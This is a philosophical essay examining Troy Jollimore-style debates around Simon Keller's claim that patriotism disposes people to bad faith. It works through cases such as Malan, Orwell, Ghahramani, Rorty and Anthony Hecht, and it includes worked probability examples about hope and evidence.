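Callan objects that Keller shifts between two meanings of "country". The state-centric sense refers to the state, with its government and official projects, and the community-centric sense to a community of people, or several overlapping ones, who live in a territory over many generations. Malan thought the apartheid state was rotten but not the community, since he loved and admired many of his compatriots, most of them black, and could not shake off his attachment to the land and much of its culture. Callan finds something sinister in the sentence "I love my state", and argues that only love of the community could interest a democrat, who regards the state merely as a means to justice and prosperity for its people.

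Callan seems right about Malan, but his objection also makes Malan less useful to Keller's opponents. Malan condemns the state, but he endorses the community and admires so many of his compatriots that he is not an example of someone who loves a country without seeing merit in it.

Costa doubts that the community can be separated so neatly from the state, because many unjust governments have the active support of a large part of their people. In South Africa, for example, white voters chose the party that built apartheid at every general election from 1948 to 1989. Someone who loves the community therefore has to include those voters in it, and cannot put all the blame on the state. But those voters were a small minority of South Africans, and the community also included the people who fought apartheid.

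Even if we accept Keller's description of Malan, the case shows at most that a patriot cannot think her country worthless. Hardly any evidence could show that a country of forty million people is worthless, so a patriot who only had to believe there was some good in hers would have little reason to deceive herself. Keller's argument works only if she needs to believe that her country is good in some more demanding sense.

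George Orwell is a better test. He wrote "England Your England" in 1941, while German bombers were flying overhead. He describes an England of gloomy Sundays, smoky towns and antiquated criminal law, whose people are unartistic and divided by class. He also calls the English gentle, and says that anyone who comes home to England feels at once that the air is different. Most people would readily call Orwell a patriot. It is much less clear that he judged England good at its core, or needed to, because much of what he loved about it, such as the solid breakfasts and red pillar-boxes, was neither a merit nor a fault.

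### Is the dispute only about a word?

Keller has continued to hold that patriotism involves endorsement. According to Hernandez, he argued in the 2015 debate that patriotism rests on a particular positive picture of the country, not just on a belief that the country fits some positive picture. Relying on such a picture probably makes the patriot harder to correct. She could give up a single belief when the evidence went against it, but a picture of the country affects how she interprets the next piece of evidence. In his 2023 interview with Sardoč, Keller said that a patriot cannot think her country deserves her love unless she pictures it as "at its core, good". Kolodny and Frankfurt would both reject that claim. A daughter can have reason to love her father even if he is not good at his core.

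Keller could reply that a country is not a father, and that we don't call people patriots if they love their country as a daughter loves a disappointing parent. If that is his whole reply, it is only about how we use a word. Two sisters might both stand for their country's anthem and fly home to help after an earthquake. One believes that the country is fundamentally decent and would be lost without that belief. The other has no settled opinion and says that it is where she comes from. Keller's argument explains why the first sister might deceive herself, but it gives no reason to suspect the second, even if we refuse to call her a patriot.

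Keller seems to see this. He told Sardoč that he would like philosophers to ask whether one can love one's country without misrepresenting it, and to consider the question on its merits rather than through labels like "patriotism".

The factual question of how many people are like the first sister matters more than the definition. Public institutions often encourage people to be like her. Levine, in *Does reflective patriotism depend on a positive assessment of one's country's history?*, discusses guidelines for American civics teachers that raise the question of how to be honest about past wrongs while remaining "appreciative of the founding of the United States". Levine's own assessment of the American record is more critical and emphasises conquest and slavery. A pupil who learns that she should appreciate the founding is learning to endorse her country, and she will have a favourable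 view to protect when she reads about slavery. So Keller's argument may apply to many patriots even if his definition is too narrow.

### The ass and its stall

If the second sister is not in bad faith, it may be because she claims so little about her country. The eighteenth-century Swiss writer J. G. Zimmermann thought that patriotic feeling was often "no more than the love of an ass for its stall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his remark against the patriot who says only that this is her home. It argues that such love may be irrational but is surely patriotism, though not a virtuous kind. It adds that Keller may concede this in his 2007 book without changing his view of its worth.

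If Keller concedes that one can love a country without judging it good, he loses the claim that every patriot endorses her country, but he can still deny that patriotism is a virtue. He could say that patriots who endorse their country are prone to bad faith, and that the attachment of those who don't is harmless but no more admirable than the ass's.

The comparison is a little unfair, because an ass cannot ask whether its stall deserves affection or help to repair it. The encyclopedia goes on to argue that most countries are attractive enough, provided that they are free of internal turmoil, let people flourish, and allow at least some of their failings to be put right, and that such a country can warrant "conditional allegiance". But this means judging the country by its merits again, even if the standard is modest.

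Zimmermann's remark is most damaging when it comes to sacrifice, because patriots are supposed to give things up for their country. Attachment alone can justify some sacrifices. A nurse who leaves a well-paid job abroad to work in her flooded home province doesn't need to think her country is good, let alone better than others. The flood victims need a nurse, the money she gives up is her own, and her attachment explains why she chose this flood over another. *Just patriotism?* (2011) compares attachment to one's country with the deep attachments we may form to imperfect people, and that kind of attachment seems enough to permit what she does.

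A soldier may have to kill people who have no attachment to his country, and he cannot justify this to them by saying that it is his home. Keller told Sardoč that everyone should be willing to die for something, such as justice or the defeat of fascism, but that a country as such is not worth killing or dying for. If that is right, the soldier needs to know whether his cause is just, which is a different question from whether his country is good. Orwell could think that England should fight Hitler without settling whether England was good at its core. Still, a soldier who loves his country may be too ready to believe that its cause is just, even if he has never thought the country especially good.

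Attachment also seems too weak to impose a duty to stay loyal. *When should the patriot abandon their country?* (2025) argues that when people sincerely love their country but think it has betrayed its ideals, staying loyal is typically supererogatory (more than duty requires), even if they have good reasons to stay loyal. The second sister could then go on loving her country after such a betrayal, and leaving would not make her a traitor.

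## Can patriotism rest on hope and on the worth of a people?

A patriot who loves her country only because she comes from it does not need to deceive herself, but she can say little to anyone who asks why it deserves her sacrifices. Callan thinks a patriot can answer that question without praising her country's record. She is working for the welfare of its people, and she only has to believe that they can reasonably hope to live under just institutions. Her patriotism would then have a justification, as Keller says it must, but one that bad news about the country's past could not easily destroy.

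### "I will still have Iran"

Callan's example is Zarah Ghahramani, who studied languages at Tehran University and in 2000 joined peaceful protests against the government. Two policemen seized her on her way home from class. In *Prisoner of a symbol*, Ghahramani describes a month in Evin prison, where interrogators kept her in a tiny concrete cell, lashed her, threatened to execute her and told her to confess to espionage. In the end she was willing to sign anything. They released her only because friends outside had paid the right people.

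In another account, which Callan quotes, she recalls telling herself one morning that if she survived she would still have her country, "Because Evin was not Iran." She told herself that it was just a prison, like those in a hundred countries, and that the interrogators could never have Iran. The thought consoled her that day but not the next, though she kept repeating the words.

The Iran Ghahramani had in mind was a community of people, not the state that had locked her up. Callan argues that to love something is to want it to flourish, so anyone who loves a country needs some idea of what flourishing would mean for it. Ghahramani imagined a tolerant and humane Iran, an ideal she took as much from the Spanish poet Federico García Lorca as from the medieval Persian poets.

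Keller's argument seems to imply that she needs the Persian part of this inheritance to be good. She would then be disposed to bad faith whenever a critic said Saadi was a poor poet or Hafez a defender of Islamic autocracy. Callan finds this implausible. If the critic were right about Hafez, she would lose a source of inspiration but would have just as much reason to want the torture to stop.

### The origin of a love and its justification

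Callan separates how Ghahramani came to love Iran from what justifies her love. The story of how she came to love it involves poems and is particular to her. The justification starts with Iran's people, who numbered more than 70 million when Callan wrote. Whether they and their descendants can live decent lives depends heavily on whether they can together create and keep just political institutions. Iranians are presumably as able to do this as anyone else, so it is reasonable to hope that they will. A person whose love of Iran leads her to work for such institutions is responding to the dignity and welfare of all these people, which matter more than almost anything else.

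Suppose a woman becomes a doctor because she admires her uncle, a surgeon, and later learns that he faked his results. She may be heartbroken, but her patients are no less worth treating. Similarly, if a patriot learns from the archives that her country committed a massacre, her living compatriots matter no less. Keller's patriot, however, has to fear such a discovery because she needs her country to be fundamentally good.

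But Ghahramani does not sound much like Callan's patriot. In a commentary written some years after her release, she calls Iran by far the most sophisticated state in the Middle East and says that its history and culture make her "flush with pride". She takes the monuments at Isfahan, Mashhad and Yazd as evidence of "the more persistent character of Islam in Iran". This is close to the habit Keller complains of, of deciding that one's country's crimes do not represent its true nature. If we can learn nothing about Iran from Evin because a hundred countries have such prisons, it is hard to see why we could learn much from the monuments, since a hundred countries have splendid buildings too.

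Callan could reply that Ghahramani's pride is part of the story of her love. He asks for the best justification she could give, whether or not she gives it. But Keller's argument concerns what a patriot believes her love requires. Like the son in Callan's example, a patriot can have a very good justification available and still be in bad faith because she relies on a worse one. So Callan has shown that patriots can avoid bad faith, which is all he set out to show, but we still do not know how many do. Ghahramani does judge other countries by the same standard, which counts in her favour. When she thinks of Evin she also thinks of Guantánamo Bay and Abu Ghraib, and she says that if she protests again her message will be "A plague on all your prisons."

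### Why this people?

Iranians matter no more than Afghans or Peruvians. If the worth of a people justifies loving a country, it seems to justify Ghahramani in loving Peru, or everyone in loving every country. She might say that Iranians are her people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on patriotism argues that the word "my" cannot by itself show that an attitude is morally valuable. If it could, tribalists and racists could defend their attitudes in the same way.

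The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom the entry quotes, treated duties to compatriots as a division of labour. Each of us can usually do more good for people near us, so humanity does best if we look after our own first. Ghahramani speaks Persian and knows how Tehran works, which makes her more useful there than in Lima. But Goodin conceded that on this view "'our fellow countrymen' are not so very special after all". If she settles abroad and could now help more people by volunteering at a local clinic, then on this view she should turn her attention to the clinic. A patriot might agree to volunteer there but still worry about Tehran.

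The worth of Iran's people explains why it is worth working for just institutions there, and a Norwegian has that reason too. But Ghahramani's relationship with Iran explains why she in particular cares so much about it. Similarly, a father can think that all children equally deserve to be looked after and still have a special reason to look after his daughter.

If a patriot combines the two reasons, Keller's comparison between neighbouring countries loses its force. Danes and Norwegians have equal worth as human beings, so a Dane who relies on that worth does not need Denmark to be better than Norway and has no reason to avoid reading about Norway.

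### Concern for the country's moral record

Primoratz says another reason for a person to care about her own country in particular is that she may share responsibility for what it does. He distinguishes worldly patriots, who want their country to be safe, rich and influential, from ethical patriots, who want it to act justly at home and abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ethical patriot would support research into the wrongs in her country's history and want it to apologise or make amends for them.

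Suppose a government drives two thousand villagers off their land to build a dam, and a woman in the capital gets cheap electricity from it. She did not order the evictions and may have voted against the people who did. Still, she benefits from them, and that gives the villagers a claim on her that they do not have on a stranger in another country. According to Hernandez's review of the 2015 debate, Primoratz also argues that citizens are better placed than foreigners to know which of their country's laws and activities are unjust, and that their government is more likely to listen to them. None of these reasons depends on the mere fact that the country is one's own.

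Ethical patriotism also gives a person a reason to want the truth, because she cannot make amends for evictions if she has persuaded herself that the villagers left voluntarily. This gives her some protection against bad faith, but it is incomplete because she regards her country's moral record as partly her own, so a bad record reflects on her. She may also come to take pride in how honestly her country has faced its past, and then be slow to believe that the compensation never reached the villagers.

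Keller and Kleinig objected that what Primoratz describes is collective responsibility. According to Hernandez, Primoratz replied that one can feel collective responsibility for many groups but can be an ethical patriot only if the group is one's country. This specifies the group but does not show that the attitude involves love. A woman who rather dislikes her country could campaign for the villagers out of fairness. If she counts as an ethical patriot, then Primoratz has defended something very close to the good citizenship that Keller would put in patriotism's place. If love is also required, the evictions do not explain why she should feel it.

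### An unfinished story

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that Keller may give too little weight to aspiration. Some major defenders of patriotism think of a country as a project, as MacIntyre did, or as an unfinished story. These patriots need an honest belief, generally supported by evidence, that their country can do better and that they can help, but they do not have to believe that it has done well. The entry grants Keller that such an aspiration can hide its own bad-faith story.

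The American philosopher Richard Rorty held the best-known view of this kind. According to Liberal Currents' *Lessons for the Left*, he thought countries need national pride as people need self-respect, because without it they do not try to improve. Suppose someone has done something she believes she should have died rather than do. She can kill herself, live in endless self-disgust, or try to live so that she never does it again. Rorty thought the American left after Vietnam wavered between the first two, and he recommended the third.

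He also wrote that "our country has a history, but not a nature". If he was right, a patriot cannot dismiss a massacre as foreign to her country's real nature. A campaigner whose slogan was "This is not who we are" would have to replace it with something like "We must not do this again", which historical evidence could not refute.

But Rorty's hope still depended on the past. In an essay quoted in Nagel's *Is America worth keeping?* (2022), he said there was no reason to deny that the United States had been racist and imperialist, and every reason to remember that it had been "capable of reforming itself, over and over again". This is a historical claim, and a patriot can get it wrong by remembering only the reforms that lasted. After the Civil War, for example, black men in the South won the vote, but within a few decades Southern states had taken it away from most of them. Still, Rorty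 needed less from history than Keller's patriot does, since a country can reform itself repeatedly without being good at its core.

Some of what Rorty said about history would make the problem worse. He thought a country's story could not be told without myth, and that arguments about the American past were really about "which hopes to allow ourselves and which to forgo". If patriots may choose a history for the hopes it supports, they may do openly what Keller accuses them of doing in secret. But whether a state took the vote away from its black citizens does not depend on what we hope. Nagel calls Rorty's general denial of objective truth "exceptionally implausible", and Rorty's patriotism is better off without it.

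Rorty meant this patriotism only for citizens of working democracies. He thought it was bad for people under a dictatorship to let their citizenship shape their moral identity. That would rule out Ghahramani, whose patriotism is much easier to admire than most. Rorty was probably thinking of people who identify with a dictator's state, whereas she identified with the people it ruled.

### When is hope for a country unreasonable?

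Costa doubts that the worth of a people and their capacity for justice can support as much hope as Callan wants. Where an unjust government is popular, a patriot who wants to change it must also change the people and their political culture. And the capacity Callan appeals to is merely formal, like the capacity for autonomy that Kant attributed to every rational being. Nearly any healthy adult could learn to swim, but this is a poor reason to expect a particular fifty-year-old man who hates water to be swimming by summer. Peoples who lived under tyrants for centuries also had the capacity for justice. Because Callan's premise is true of every people at every time, we cannot use it to judge when hope is reasonable.

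Costa adds that under very hostile circumstances, continuing to hope looks like bad faith again, because it means refusing to accept harsh facts about one's country. It may also keep people from seeing the practical alternatives.

Whether she is right depends on what hope involves. On the standard account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hope, to hope for something is to want it and believe it is possible, however unlikely. A prisoner who thinks there is one chance in fifty that her country will be free in her lifetime can therefore hope for it without deceiving herself. She is in bad faith only if her hope leads her to think the chance is better than the evidence suggests. But hope in this minimal sense would not justify much. The entry also describes Adrienne Martin's view that a hopeful person treats the chance as good enough to act on. So a patriot's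 hope can be unreasonable because she overestimates the chance, or because she estimates it correctly but risks too much on it.

The evidence that matters concerns particulars, such as whether soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, whether earlier reforms lasted, and how many people approve of the injustice. To see how such evidence might add up, suppose a campaigner wants her government to stop torturing prisoners. She starts out 50% confident that the government is responsive, meaning that it sometimes gives way to protest. If it is responsive, each year's campaign has a 50% chance of winning some concession. If it isn't, the chance is only 10%. The chance of a year without a concession is therefore 50% if the government is responsive and 90% if it isn't, so each such year multiplies her odds that it is responsive by 5/9.

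| Failed campaigns | Credence that the government is responsive | Chance that the next campaign wins a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% |

After five failures she should be almost sure that the government is not responsive. That doesn't mean she should give up, since a 12% chance of a concession may well be worth another petition, though it is much less likely to be worth asking students to march past armed police. For each thing she might do, the chance can become too low to justify the effort and risk, but no single figure makes every hope for a country unreasonable.

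She could also give up too early. William James, whom the entry on hope discusses, asked why being fooled by hope should be so much worse than being fooled by fear. Under a dictatorship the evidence for despair is often unreliable, because people who hate the government have good reason to hide their hatred. At the start of 1989, hardly anyone in East Germany expected the Berlin Wall to open that year.

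### Would a hopeful patriot notice?

The campaigner might easily fail to notice that her chances were falling. It rained on the first march, her best organiser was in jail for the second, and an earthquake kept the third out of the newspapers. If she decides that each campaign would have failed whatever the government was like, she will still put her chances at 50% after five years.

She may also have a motive to reason in this way. Callan holds that patriotism, as a political virtue, requires hope, while love of country does not. He uses this to explain why it might be wrong to call Rian Malan a patriot, since the mood of Malan's book is despair. But if a patriot who loses hope is no longer a patriot, anyone who cares about being one has a reason to keep hoping whatever the evidence shows. Keller's argument then applies to her, with hope in place of endorsement. Callan accepts that people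 whose hopes are under threat may fall into bad faith, but he considers this a symptom of desperation, not part of patriotism. Schopenhauer thought the tendency was more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that hope makes what we wish for look probable.

Hope might itself require endorsement. Ariel Meirav has argued that to hope for something, we must regard the outside factor it depends on as good. For a patriot that factor is largely her compatriots, so she would have to think well of them to hope. The entry casts doubt on this, because people seem able to hope in unjust political circumstances while thinking the outside factor is bad. Ghahramani's friends, for instance, did not need a high opinion of officials to hope that the officials would take their money.

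Even so, a hopeful patriot is better placed than the patriot Keller describes, because she can admit what she wants. She can say that she badly wants the torture to stop and that the chances are poor. Rorty took a similar position. As Nagel reports, Rorty thought the caste system created by slavery would quite likely outlast the growth of a large black middle class, yet he urged Americans to keep trying for "a classless and casteless society".

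In *Inquiring About the Future*, Vazard argues that rational hope also requires a person to stay curious about whether her hope will come true. Her example is Rita, a physicist who enters a NASA competition every year. Rita lowers her expectations a little after each rejection, but she no longer wonders who won or how many projects NASA accepts. Vazard thinks this is irrational, because the facts that made an aim worth pursuing can change without our noticing. She contrasts hope with faith, which rules out this kind of inquiry on the account she follows. A patriot who says she will always believe in her country and does not want to hear how the last campaign went has faith in this sense. The campaigner should ask former prisoners whether anything has changed and find out what worked in other countries. Staying curious may be harder for her than for Rita, because Rita can drop out of a competition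 without feeling she has deserted anyone.

The campaigner's concern for the people she is trying to help should make her ask how likely she is to succeed. If she overestimates the chance of success, some of them will go to prison for nothing. A patriot who overrates her country's founders seldom suffers for the mistake or sees anyone else suffer for it. If the welfare of the campaigner's people justifies her patriotism, it also gives her a strong reason to judge the odds accurately.

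That reason is easiest to ignore from a distance, because an exile can spend years urging others to protest without suffering when she is wrong. Ghahramani, writing from the safety of her new home, was reluctant to do this, and asked what right she had to encourage young women to risk their lives when "I got out while I could."

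## Do all patriots fall into bad faith, and would that make patriotism a vice?

A patriot has little reason to deceive herself if her patriotism doesn't depend on a judgment of her country, or if she works for its people with a realistic idea of her chances of success. Keller's wording leaves some room for such people. In his 2007 book, as Kleinig quotes it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he called the patriot's tendency to bad faith "inevitable, or almost inevitable", and said that patriotism is "certainly not a virtue, and is probably a vice". His 2005 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, claimed only "a clear presumptive case" against patriotism. Kleinig complains that critics have to work hard because of these qualifiers.

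Keller claims that every patriot, or almost every one, is disposed to deceive herself about her country. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that every patriot does deceive herself, which a single honest patriot would refute. Hardly anyone disputes the much weaker claim that many patriots deceive themselves. Even Costa, who thinks Keller goes too far, agrees that bad faith too often sustains patriotism, which is one of her reasons for not advocating patriotic forms of civic education.

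To condemn patriotism as a trait, Keller has to show that the trait itself tends to lead people to deceive themselves. Showing that many patriots do so is not enough, just as the arrogance of many rich people does not make wealth a vice.

### Anthony Hecht's lost patriotism

The American poet Anthony Hecht fought in Germany as an infantryman at the end of the Second World War. According to On the Seawall, he saw American soldiers gun down women and children outside a small town in the Ruhr Valley. Callan quotes Hecht's account from an interview published in 1999. Hecht's company had lost several men and had then come under mortar fire. Some time after the shelling stopped, five or six women came over the far hill, leading small children by the hand and waving white flags tied to sticks and broom handles. They walked slowly because of the children. When they were about halfway across, two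 of the company's machine guns opened fire and killed them all.

The company later took the enemy position and found that the German troops had left. For the rest of the day the men talked loudly about what the women might have been carrying, such as bombs, or radios for directing artillery. Hecht put it all down to panic, guilt and fury at the company's losses. He said the morning left him "without the least vestige of patriotism or national pride". The men were not vicious in ordinary life, but he no longer felt close to any of them.

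Costa thinks Hecht is a clear counterexample to Keller. Hecht had been willing to die for his country, and losing his patriotism mattered a great deal to him, so it would be hasty to say he had never been much of a patriot. Yet he did not explain away what he saw. Costa concludes that some people are deeply patriotic, without bad faith, until they meet evidence that compels them to change their minds. They may have believed false things about their country before that, but only because they trusted their parents and teachers.

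The case is less clear than she suggests. Costa says that Hecht revised his ideas about what his country stood for, but Hecht describes losing a feeling. Callan remarks that trauma can destroy a capacity for love, and Literary Matters' *A Far from Comic Plot* attributes a breakdown that Hecht suffered in 1947 to post-traumatic stress. If the shooting ended his patriotism as a car crash might end someone's love of driving, we learn little from it about how he weighed evidence. Keller could also point out that Hecht kept his honesty and lost his patriotism, as one would expect if the two are hard to combine.

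The example of Hecht's comrades doesn't clearly support Keller either. They raised doubts they would hardly have raised if Germans had shot American women. But they also had their own guilt to escape, and men who had shot civilians in a private feud would probably have talked the same way.

### Could his loyalty have been overwhelmed?

Callan suggested to Costa another reply Keller might make. Hecht may have been disposed to self-deception all along, but what he saw was so terrible that it overwhelmed the disposition. Costa objects that this seems to make Keller's thesis irrefutable. If a patriot explains the evidence away, she is in bad faith, and if she accepts it, Keller can always say she had some bad faith deep inside her.

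The reply could be right, because a biased person can still give way to very strong evidence. Suppose a soldier is 95% sure, odds of 19 to 1, that his comrades would never shoot civilians on purpose. Then he sees them do it, and what he sees is 10,000 times as likely if he was wrong about them as if he was right. Even if loyalty led him to treat it as only 100 times as likely, his odds would fall to 19 to 100. Despite this large bias, he would now be 84% sure that his comrades would shoot civilians on purpose.

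But Keller can't assume that Hecht was like this soldier without knowing how Hecht reacted to weaker evidence. Suppose that a month earlier the soldier had read a report of a similar shooting, and that such a report was four times as likely if his comrades would do such things as if they would not. An unbiased reader's confidence in the comrades would drop from 95% to 83%, while that of a reader who treated the report as only 1.2 times as likely would drop to 94%. So we can test whether someone has the disposition, but only with evidence weak enough for a biased person to resist. We don't know how Hecht took such reports before that morning, so his story is weaker evidence for either side than it first seems.

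### Explaining evidence away

Costa would not infer bad faith from a response to one report, even in the soldier who stays at 94%. She calls the habit of fitting new data to existing beliefs the "strategy of accommodation" and thinks nobody could keep a coherent picture of the world without it.

Astronomers used the strategy in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was the cause. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. Looking for Vulcan was reasonable, but it would not have been reasonable to keep inventing planets each time the last one failed to appear.

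A patriot can likewise suppose that a report of a massacre has left something out. Whether she is in bad faith depends a good deal on whether she then tries to check. The astronomers checked by pointing their telescopes where Neptune ought to be. Hecht's comrades could have searched the bodies for bombs and radios, but Hecht mentions only that they talked.

Costa thinks that patriotism without bad faith has to be fragile, because a patriot who judges her country accurately may one day be so disappointed that she gives up her loyalty. Costa adds that patriotism that unpleasant truths could easily shatter is unlikely to do much good for long.

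"Fragile" may be too strong. My trust in my bank would end if it stole my savings, but if the bank is honest, my trust may last a lifetime. Similarly, how long an honest patriotism lasts depends on what the country does and how much the patriot expects of it. If Hecht's patriotism required that ordinary Americans would never do what his company did, hardly any country that has fought a long war could have met that standard.

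### Is patriotism corrupting or only easily corrupted?

Kleinig mostly accepts Keller's description of much patriotism. But he objects that Keller condemns all patriotism on the basis of a distorted kind, as if a critique of romantic love could show that love is perverse. Kleinig says that loyalty is easily corrupted, but that this doesn't mean loyalty is corrupting. He points out that people learn patriotism very young and that those in power constantly manipulate it. According to Hernandez, Kleinig argued in the 2015 debate that patriots who know how easily their loyalty goes wrong can be virtuously patriotic.

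These views lead to different predictions. If loyalty itself corrupts judgment, people should make more excuses for their country the more attached they are to it, even if nobody has taught them to think it superior. If Kleinig is right, the excuses should come mainly from propaganda and schooling, and people who are attached to their country without those influences should judge it about as fairly as anyone else does.

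Psychologists draw a distinction that would help to test this. *From Threat to Challenge*, a review of research on historical trauma, separates attachment to a group, which means valuing one's membership and being committed to the group, from glorification, which adds a belief in the group's superiority and deference to its authorities. In the research it reviews, people who glorify their group tend to defend its violence, for instance by dehumanising outsiders. This gives Kleinig only limited support, because glorification by definition includes unconditional loyalty, so we would expect glorifiers to make excuses. Keller's patriot also falls between the two types, since she has to think her country good but need not think it better than others.

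An experiment in *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes* comes closer to Keller's prediction. About 240 people considered wrongs in which their own group was either the perpetrator or the victim, and the researchers measured how far they accepted thoughts that excused the perpetrators. People who identified strongly with their country averaged 6.26 when their own side was guilty and 2.71 when it was the victim, a gap of 3.55 points. People who identified weakly averaged 5.23 and 3.10, a gap of 2.13. Keller would expect the gap to grow with identification, and it did. But it was already large among weak identifiers, so the strength of their loyalty explains only part of it. The experiment also doesn't show whether attachment or glorification made the difference.

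Making excuses for a crime is also different from refusing to believe evidence. Princeton University's *Triumphalism and the Inconvenient Truth* (2023) outlines a 2020 survey and a two-wave 2021 experiment in which the political scientist Haifeng Huang tested how people in China respond to unwelcome facts. He found that the Chinese public widely overestimated China's reputation abroad. A University of Pennsylvania summary cites a 2020 Pew survey in which 73% of respondents around the world viewed China negatively. When Huang told people what foreigners really thought, they substantially corrected their beliefs, and the effect lasted. Their evaluations of China and its system of government also changed, but only moderately.

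Most of these people had probably made an honest mistake, since the Chinese media select foreign news that is favourable to China. They corrected it when told the truth, which counts against the idea that most people resist any bad news about their country. But Keller's patriot can accept that foreigners dislike her country and decide that they are wrong, so believing in its popularity abroad matters less to her than other beliefs about it. A better test would show people evidence that their own country's courts or founding ideals were much worse than they thought, along with matching evidence about a foreign country. If attachment without glorification made them discount only the evidence about their own country, Keller would be right and Kleinig wrong.

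### From bad faith to vice

Even if patriots are disposed to bad faith, it takes a further step to call patriotism a vice. As Callan explains Keller's view, a tendency to bad faith is a full vice when the beliefs and choices it distorts bear on serious moral matters. A supporter who miscounts a footballer's goals does no harm, but a patriot's beliefs about her country can affect whether she supports a war. Hernandez gives the example of Americans who went on justifying the invasion of Iraq because there could have been weapons of mass destruction there. Keller also told Sardoč that he suspects patriotic love "might prime us to minimize horrible acts".

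Because the case is only presumptive, a defender of patriotism can try to rebut it. In a 2018 lecture, Galston granted that Keller had identified a dangerous tendency that most of us can probably feel in ourselves. But patriots can acknowledge their country's mistakes and try to make up for them. Galston says that nobody ever accused Ronald Reagan of lacking patriotism, yet Reagan formally apologised for the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Galston places patriotism between blind zeal for one's country and culpable indifference to it. His model of a reasonable patriot is Carl Schurz, who left Germany after the failed revolution of 1848, became a Union general and a US senator, and said of his adopted country, "if right, to be kept right; if wrong, to be set right."

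Reagan's apology shows that a patriot can admit a national crime, which Keller never denied. It came in 1988, more than forty years after the internment, and in it Reagan said that the nation was reaffirming its commitment to equal justice. Keller expects patriots to respond this way, treating the crime as a departure from what the country really is. Schurz's motto is a good one, but he could set his country right only if he could tell when it was wrong, and Keller thinks loyalty damages that ability.

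### Do states need patriots?

Galston's instrumental defence, that patriotism helps governments to keep people safe, would work even if patriots were often in bad faith. He concludes that patriotism will be "a necessary virtue" as long as there are many countries and evil endures. In Cato Unbound's *Final Thoughts on Patriotism* (2008), he argued that without patriotism the United States and its Constitution would have ended a century and a half earlier. The political theorist Steven Smith, in Arizona PBS's *Steven Smith* (2022), argues that a democracy needs patriotism because it needs citizens who feel that they have a stake in a common enterprise, whereas tyrannies govern from the top down and do not much need it.

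The Civil War is an awkward example for Galston, because many of the Confederates who nearly destroyed the Union were also fighting for what they took to be their country. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* asks whether everyone would be better off with "multilateral disarmament" if we need patriotism mainly to defend ourselves against other people's patriotism. Perhaps we would, but a country that gave up patriotism before others did might not survive.

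In the 2015 debate, Keller replied that we do not know whether states need patriots. West Germany, for instance, did well in the late twentieth century without much patriotic feeling. This is some evidence that courts, schools and elections can work without patriotism. It is weaker evidence about defence, because West Germany had American, British and French troops on its soil. Hecht had already lost his patriotism when American troops liberated the concentration camp at Flossenbürg, and he was still serving, but military discipline would have kept him there whatever he felt.

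Keller denies that a state's need for patriots would make patriotism a virtue. In his review of Kleinig's 2014 book *On Loyalty and Loyalties*, he compares loyalty with pretence. Children's games, plays and some scientific advances depend on the ability to pretend, but nobody thinks that a general disposition to pretend is a virtue. Some kinds of pretending are just very valuable in some circumstances. He says the same of loyalty, and protests that he never called loyalty in general a vice. He is harsher about patriotism, but by the end of the 2015 debate, Archard reports, he allowed that it might be a "necessary vice" if good citizenship depends on the fellow-feeling it provides.

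If Costa is right that honest patriotism is fragile, Galston's argument has a further difficulty. A government at war wants soldiers whose loyalty will survive bad news, so it has a reason to prefer people who do not look too closely at what their country does. The need for patriots in wartime may therefore justify something closer to blind zeal than to Schurz's attitude.

### Good citizenship and ironic patriotism

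Keller would rather have good citizens than patriots. In *Civic Motivation and Globalization* (2017), he describes a "worldly citizen", who is strongly committed to her state but does not identify primarily with her country. Her commitment derives from other things she cares about and from an accurate understanding of her place in her community and the wider world. She might vote, pay her taxes and sit on juries because her neighbours depend on the courts and hospitals, and because this is the state whose laws she can help to change. If she reads that the courts are unfair, she has a reason to try to improve them, and she has no love of country that the news could threaten.

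A patriot will find this rather thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patriots' concern for their country and compatriots goes beyond what the law requires of citizens. A derived commitment may not lead people to make large sacrifices. But Smith's argument supports Keller's proposal about as well as it supports patriotism, since someone can feel she has a stake in a common enterprise without loving her country. Keller told Sardoč that people often assume a good citizen's allegiance is the same as a patriot's, and that philosophers have argued about this less than they should.

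For people who want to keep some patriotic feeling, Keller recommends ironic patriotism, which they can turn off when things get serious. He would say the same about loyalty to a church or a football club. Ironic patriotism escapes his argument because the argument applies only to serious loyalties. An ironic patriot can believe during a World Cup match that every foul against her team was deliberate, but when her government proposes a bombing, she stops taking sides and reads the evidence as a foreigner might.

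This kind of patriotism would be of no use to Galston, because people would turn it off just when he thinks a state needs it. It may also be hard to turn off. Keller says he forms a judgment "very quickly" when an umpire makes a controversial decision against Geelong, which suggests he does not first decide to be biased. A woman who has enjoyed flattering stories about her country for years, without taking them quite seriously, will still know them much better than the unflattering ones. If a war comes, she may sincerely try to set her patriotism aside and still judge the war by what the flattering stories have taught her.

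## Does being a good patriot require favourable beliefs, as friendship may?

Keller wants patriots to be able to turn their bias off, but he does not ask the same of friends. Keller (2007), in *Friendship and belief*, recalls an episode of the sitcom *Friends* in which Joey and Chandler are driving to Las Vegas, where Joey has an acting job that he hopes will make his career. During a game of quick questions and answers, Joey asks whether this will be his big break, and Chandler says "No" before he can stop himself. Joey feels betrayed and throws him out of the car. The point of the game is to blurt out answers, so Chandler has not been tactless. In Keller's view, Joey is hurt by what Chandler believes, and a really good friend would have held more optimistic beliefs "whether the evidence supported those beliefs or not".

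If friendship can require favourable beliefs, perhaps patriotism can too. A patriot who thinks better of her country than the evidence warrants could then say she is only doing what a loyal person should.

### A rumour about Sam

Keller first defended this view of friendship in 2004, and Sarah Stroud defended a similar one in 2006. Stroud imagines hearing that your friend Sam slept with someone and never returned her calls, even though he knew this would break her heart. You would probably believe the story about a stranger. Stroud thinks a good friend of Sam's will question the source, look for a kinder explanation and, if the story holds up, fit it into a kinder portrait of him. In Flowerree's retelling in *Epistemic Partiality*, acquaintances will conclude that Sam is an inconsiderate jerk, while his friend sees a good heart with a "fickle enthusiasm and appetite for female charm".

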